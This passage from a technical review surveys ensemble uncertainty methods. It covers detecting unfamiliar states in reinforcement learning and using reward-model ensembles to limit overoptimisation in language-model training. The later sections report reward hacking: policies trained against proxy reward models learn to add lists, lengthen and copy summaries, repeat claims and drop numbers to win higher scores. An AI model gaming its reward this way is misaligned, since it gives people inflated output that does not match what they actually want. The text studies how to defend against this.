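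The agent's policy determines which states are familiar. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that for an offline agent, the familiar states are those in its dataset. For an agent with a memory, they include states from current and past policies. For PPO, they are only a narrow band around the paths that the latest policy takes. A state can therefore be familiar to one agent but not to another trained in the same environment.

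Training an ensemble with PPO is difficult because PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the policy it is training. If each member learns from its own actions, the members visit different states and no longer have the same training data. If they pool their experience, each learns mostly from actions that other members chose.

Bykovets and colleagues pooled the experience of four networks in their main experiments. They compared this ensemble with dropout, a dropout variant that removes random connections instead of units, and Masksembles, which divides one network into a few fixed parts whose overlap the user can set.

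The researchers created unfamiliar states for simulated robots by changing gravity, friction or the size of body parts. For Atari games, they used recordings of human players on levels that the agents had never reached. The table gives rewards and the area under the ROC curve for disagreement between value estimates.

| Task | Reward, ordinary PPO | Reward, ensemble | Reward, Masksembles | Detection, ensemble | Detection, Masksembles |
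|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,057 | 713 | 2,674 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 5,190 | 989 | 4,885 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Walker2d | 2,959 | 129 | 2,328 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Swimmer | 179 | 26 | 151 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 123 | 3,524 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 210 | 1,856 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The ensemble earned far less reward than ordinary PPO on every task. Its detection score of 0.97 on Walker2d is misleading because the policy had collapsed and led to almost the same states every time, which made any other state easy to detect. An agent can therefore get an excellent detection score because it has learned very little.

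Adding members improved detection, but rewards stayed flat or fell slightly. Bykovets and colleagues also tried 190 combinations of settings for each method on each robot task. Some ensembles detected unfamiliar states well but had weak policies, while Masksembles had more settings that did well on both detection and reward. This search used noisy observations as the unfamiliar states, which made detection easier. The results in the table come mostly from settings tuned for ordinary PPO, and Masksembles had a wider network on half-cheetah. An ensemble might therefore do better if a specialist tuned it.

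An appendix reports a test of an ensemble closer to the 2017 method. The researchers trained five agents separately, gave each a quarter of the usual experience, and combined them in groups of four. On Swimmer, the agents scored 171 on average when the researchers picked one of them to act, but only 0.4 when they combined the agents' actions, because the agents had learned policies that did not work together.

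As a way to detect unfamiliar states, disagreement between the agents' value estimates scored between 0.16 and 0.34 on the four tasks tested, meaning that it tended to be higher in familiar states. This can happen because each value network predicts the return of its own agent's policy. If one agent swims well and expects 150, and another swims badly and expects 50, their estimates differ by 100 even if both are correct. In an image ensemble, by contrast, all members are predicting the same correct label.

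### Disagreement between equally good actions

Unlike a photograph, which usually has one correct label, a state can have several correct actions, so ensemble members may choose different actions even in familiar states. Bykovets and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on a policy's confidence in its top action. On the Atari games, that confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.53 at detecting unfamiliar states, which is close to guessing.

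In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in a 10 by 10 grid. They trained an ensemble of agents to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, then added one obstacle of a type the agents had never seen. The agents could move up, down, left or right. From a square diagonal to the goal, moving sideways first is as good as moving vertically first, so the agents often split their votes there.

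The researchers measured agreement by counting the votes for each action and taking the variance of the four counts. Suppose there are eight agents.

| Votes for up, down, left, right | Variance of the counts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | Agreement |
| 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | Two good routes, or confusion |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | No preference |

To distinguish between the two explanations in the middle row, Eilers and colleagues replaced the unknown obstacle with a known one and took the vote again. If the vote is still split 4–4, the variance is 4 both times, so the difference is zero. If all eight agents now agree, the difference is 8, so the unknown obstacle probably caused the split.

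They then calculated how often an agent would hit the unknown obstacle if it took another route whenever the detector raised an alarm. At similar false-alarm rates, the correction reduced the probability of a hit by about 37% compared with the simple vote.

| Detector | Probability of hitting the obstacle | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | – |
| Vote variance | 0.39% | 11.5% |
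| Vote variance with correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The correction requires someone to know which object is unfamiliar and what to replace it with, and a real detector would have to determine both automatically. Eilers and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable substitute to future work.

An ensemble of Q-functions is less vulnerable to this problem if the detector uses the members' value estimates instead of their votes. Suppose two actions are both worth 10. One member estimates them at 10.1 and 9.9, and another at 9.9 and 10.1. The members vote for different actions, but their value estimates for each action differ by only 0.2.

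### New states that leave the estimates unchanged

Members can also agree in an unfamiliar state, because their value estimates may not depend on what has changed. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, with no time limit and $\gamma=0.99$. A policy that never drops the pole has a value of $1/(1-0.99)=100$ in every state it visits. Every member can fit this experience by predicting 100 everywhere, including in states from which the pole will fall. Osband and colleagues described the same kind of problem for an agent that has seen only zero rewards.

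If the ensemble's members agree in an unfamiliar state, whether that is a failure depends on what the alarm is for. If the walls of a maze change colour and the best route stays the same, an alarm would not protect the agent's reward. But a faulty sensor can be dangerous even when each of its readings looks normal.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) simulated delayed observations in LunarLander by replacing each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation is a state that the rocket passed through, so checking states one at a time reveals nothing unusual. The best of their eight detectors, which compared predicted and observed transitions, scored only 0.697.

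### Rankings against density and distance detectors

The delay was one of nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which also include sensor noise, a stuck engine and altered physics. A detector's score may drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, a problem that doesn't arise with separate images. If a fault begins a third of the way through, comparing scores before and after that point can make the drift look like detection. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free run with the same seed. This correction lowered the measured performance of one detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge, from 0.90 to 0.54.

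*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies per environment. The overall ranking uses only the four faults that worked in every environment. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for six detectors from both studies.

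| Detector | LunarLander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a dynamics ensemble | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Statistics of recent observations | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Disagreement of a dynamics ensemble | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the training states | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| Kernel density of the training states | 0.730 | 0.715 |

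Disagreement ranked fourth of eight methods in the first study and ninth of fifteen in the second. On average, it beat Mahalanobis distance in both studies, while kernel density did slightly better than disagreement in the first and much worse in the second. The ranking also depended on the environment. On Acrobot, a small task with a two-jointed arm, disagreement scored 0.823 and Mahalanobis distance 0.645, but on a simulated humanoid, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.959 and disagreement 0.909.

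The method in the top row of the table also uses an ensemble, but it samples several predictions of the next state from every member and measures how far the nearest one is from the actual next state. Suppose an engine is stuck, and all the members predict that firing it will lift the rocket by 2 metres. When the rocket doesn't move, the prediction error is about 2 metres, while the members' disagreement is still zero because it depends only on the state and the chosen action. An ensemble's prediction error can therefore be a good detector of changed dynamics even when its disagreement is a poor one.

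The researchers' own detector, which needs no ensemble, had the highest score in the second study, 0.958. It compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. The researchers recommend a simpler version that uses only the forward model and did about as well. Both versions average their scores over 20 steps. At a medium fault strength, this averaging raised the full detector's score by 0.040. The researchers don't describe averaging for ensemble disagreement, so the averaging may account for part of the gap.

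These results do not settle how ensembles compare with the best density methods. The density and distance detectors used the state itself (or, for images, a fixed random projection of it), while the evidential network that did well in the 2022 comparison used learned features. Also, three of the four common faults only altered the recorded observations after the run, so the agent never reacted to them.

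Neither benchmark tested ensembles of value networks, which newer methods still use. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), for example, uses disagreement between the critics of an actor-critic agent to detect unfamiliar conditions.

### Asking for help and handing over control

A detector protects an agent only if something useful happens after the alarm. Eilers and colleagues describe several earlier systems that act on an ensemble's uncertainty. Da Silva and colleagues (2020) built an agent that asks for advice during training when its value heads disagree. Hoel and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble with random priors for simulated driving, and later switched to a backup policy when the variance passed a threshold:

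$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_a \mu(s,a) & \text{if } \sigma^2(s,a)<\text{threshold}\\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the members' value estimates.

The threshold determines how often the agent interrupts its work. In the six-environment comparison, even the highest-scoring detector raised false alarms on 12.8% of fault-free steps when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. That is too many alarms for a person to answer one by one. A higher threshold would reduce the interruptions but miss more faults. Waiting for several alarms in a row would also reduce them, but Eilers and colleagues point out that the warning must come early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

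## Ensembles of reward models for language models

In the earlier cases, the reward came from the environment, and the ensembles predicted values or next states. No environment scores how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers with a high predicted reward. This training favours answers that the reward model overrates, much as an offline agent's policy favours overestimated actions. An ensemble helps if its members do not all overrate the same answers.

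### Learning a reward from comparisons

Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two answers, and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer, or head, that outputs one number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

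Rewards of 2 and 1 correspond to a 73% preference for the first answer. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. This is harmless for one reward model but not for an ensemble. Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10. The members agree completely about the preference, yet each answer's rewards have a variance of 25, and the minimum always comes from the first member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y_1)+r(x,y_2))^2$ to the loss, which centres each pair of rewards on zero.

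Developers can optimise the predicted reward in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward. The model's weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, using an algorithm such as PPO to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy $\pi$ close to its starting version $\pi_0$, so the policy maximises the average of

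$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which also serves as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the usual formula for this divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which gives 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

### Overoptimisation

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score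 rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score approximately followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$. By $d=a/b$, at four times the KL divergence of the peak, the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

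Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the true reward. On average, half of a high-scoring answer's lead over the mean score is then noise. Averaging five reward models with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a fifth, so $1/(1+0.2)$, or 83%, of the lead would come from the true reward. If the models shared half of their noise variance, that share would be only about 63%.

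But as Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of noise can slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like those in the comparisons.

### Three ways to combine rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members' rewards $r_1,\dots,r_M$:

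$$\text{mean: } \mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_m \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_m r_m \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \mu-\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (r_m-\mu)^2$$

The last two resemble the pessimistic value estimates of offline reinforcement learning. In the following example, one of five members gives answer A a much higher reward than the others do.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
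| Members' rewards | 7, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 | |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 | A |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 2.4 | B |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 2.6 | 2.5 | A |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.0 | 2.5 | B |

If the 7 is a mistake, a policy that maximises the mean will learn to exploit it. Using the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but it also gives a good answer a low reward if even one member underrates it.

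Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{-r_m/\beta}\Big)$$

The formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, and exactly that if the rewards follow a Gaussian. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives answer A a reward of 2.22, while the approximation gives 1.0, which is lower than any member's reward. The variance term penalizes an unusually high reward as much as an equally unusual low one.

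Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few members give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. Their paper is theoretical and does not test which rule produces the best policy.

### The 2023 results with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so in some experiments they flipped the labels on 25% of the pairs. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data.

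In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single proxy, with a final gold score about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

Percentage gains in reward are hard to interpret because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. With noisy labels, the ensembles' answers beat a single proxy's on only about 58% of prompts. The table gives this comparison for the smallest and largest proxies, also with noisy labels.

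| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty helped more under PPO than in best-of-$n$ sampling, perhaps because without it PPO moved the policy towards answers that only some ensemble members rated highly. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during PPO training when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$.

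Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of $\beta=0.01$ stopped it. A single proxy needed $\beta=0.2$, which noticeably lowered its performance. If one $\beta$ set both the KL and variance penalties, as in the default that Hahami and colleagues propose, a value of 0.01 would imply $\lambda=50$, a hundred times the weight that worked well here. The two penalties therefore probably need separate settings.

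Increasing the ensemble from three members to four clearly improved results, but a fifth usually added little. A proxy reward model's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict whether it would remain reliable when a policy was optimised against it. One policy trained with a single proxy answered a question about the airport nearest to Seattle by repeating many times that the airport was a major hub.

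### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

The members of each ensemble in that study started from the same pretrained language model, so only the reward head had random starting weights. In the 2017 method, the whole network did. If the pretrained features make long answers look good, every member will tend to score long answers highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of this shared start. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combined five models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tuning ensemble combined five models from one pretrained copy. The pretraining seed also determined which texts a copy learned from, so the comparison does not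 isolate the effect of the starting weights.

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the second was to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant. Both used human comparisons. The third was to write summaries consistent with their source, with rewards from models trained to predict whether one text follows from another. A still larger T5 reward model scored the results.

On ordinary test data, the reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest Reddit models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed more under optimisation. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the chosen summary 2.21 higher than the average for an unselected one. The gain was 1.96 when measured by models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when measured by models with other pretraining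 seeds. The first group therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as the second.

The next table shows how often the answer chosen by each method beat one from the starting policy, according to the T5 judge. The ensembles averaged their members' rewards and chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
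|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The mean usually did at least as well as the more cautious rules, and the minimum was generally worse. This differs from Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels, though best-of-64 sampling also applies much less optimisation than their best-of-12,500 sampling.

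Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from their starting point. The table gives the judge's average reward on the assistant task for the smallest reward models. The KL penalty gets weaker from top to bottom.

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
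| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three methods performed about equally. With the weakest penalty, all three scored below their peaks, but the pretraining ensemble had fallen much less than the others. It was not always clearly better than the fine-tuning ensemble. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and the weakest penalty, the pretraining ensemble scored 2.37, the fine-tuning ensemble 2.36, and a single model 1.73.

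The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, as a judge. Ensembles again did better than single models, but PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's had.

### Mistakes that every reward model rewarded

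Even pretraining ensembles failed when every member gave a high reward to the same simple feature. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages they shared with the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and optimisation exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. On the factual consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, and the pretraining seed made little difference.

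Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes the policy towards unfamiliar answers, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A variance penalty has almost no effect on such answers because the ensemble members agree about them.

The simulated experiments may have made ensembles look better than they are. Randomly mislabelled pairs contain no pattern for a policy to exploit, whereas real annotators slightly prefer longer answers, which a policy can exploit. If the gold model itself overrates long answers, the experiment counts the policy's longer answers as a real improvement.

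### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

The models in the 2023 experiments are small and old by current standards, and few groups could afford to pretrain five large language models to get more varied reward models. Most later work has instead looked for cheaper ways to vary one pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters with one model that has three linear heads, and reports similar gold scores for both. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, the small trainable matrices described earlier, prevented reward hacking better than linear heads did.

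Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one network by averaging their weights. The merged network takes no more computation to run than a single member, and *UMM-RM* credits the method with more reliable rewards on unfamiliar answers. However, Hahami and colleagues note that merging discards the members' disagreement, so the reward can no longer include a penalty for it. Merging also seems to depend on the members sharing a starting point in training, because the straight line between the weights of two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from the literature that ensembles and weight averaging both make reward models more robust but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

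*RewardUQ* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of the uncertainty estimates themselves. It covers ensembles of small network heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a single Bayesian linear head. It used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters for the two methods that needed the least compute and 4 billion for the others. The score rewarded confident correct predictions about which answer people preferred and penalised confident mistakes.

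The Bayesian head did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The size of the pretrained model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the pretrained network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better.

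These results weaken the case for ensembles as the default measure of reward uncertainty, but they do not show which method would best prevent overoptimisation, because *RewardUQ* does not train any policies against its reward models. All its ensembles also share one pretrained model, so it does not retest the advantage of varied pretraining. Other recent work still uses ensembles, among the baselines in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) and as one source of the uncertainty estimates that guide policy training in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025).

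### The limit set by the comparisons

More members cannot supply preferences that the annotators never expressed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model of the problem:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds no matter how developers use the comparisons, so it applies to ensembles too.

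With $p=0.001$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second term in the minimum is 6.4, so a KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise the limit. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 17%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

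The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison provides no information about answers that weren't part of it. But real reward models generalise to new answers, partly because of what they learned in pretraining. That may be why varying the pretraining seed helped in 2023 even though every ensemble member was trained on the same comparisons.
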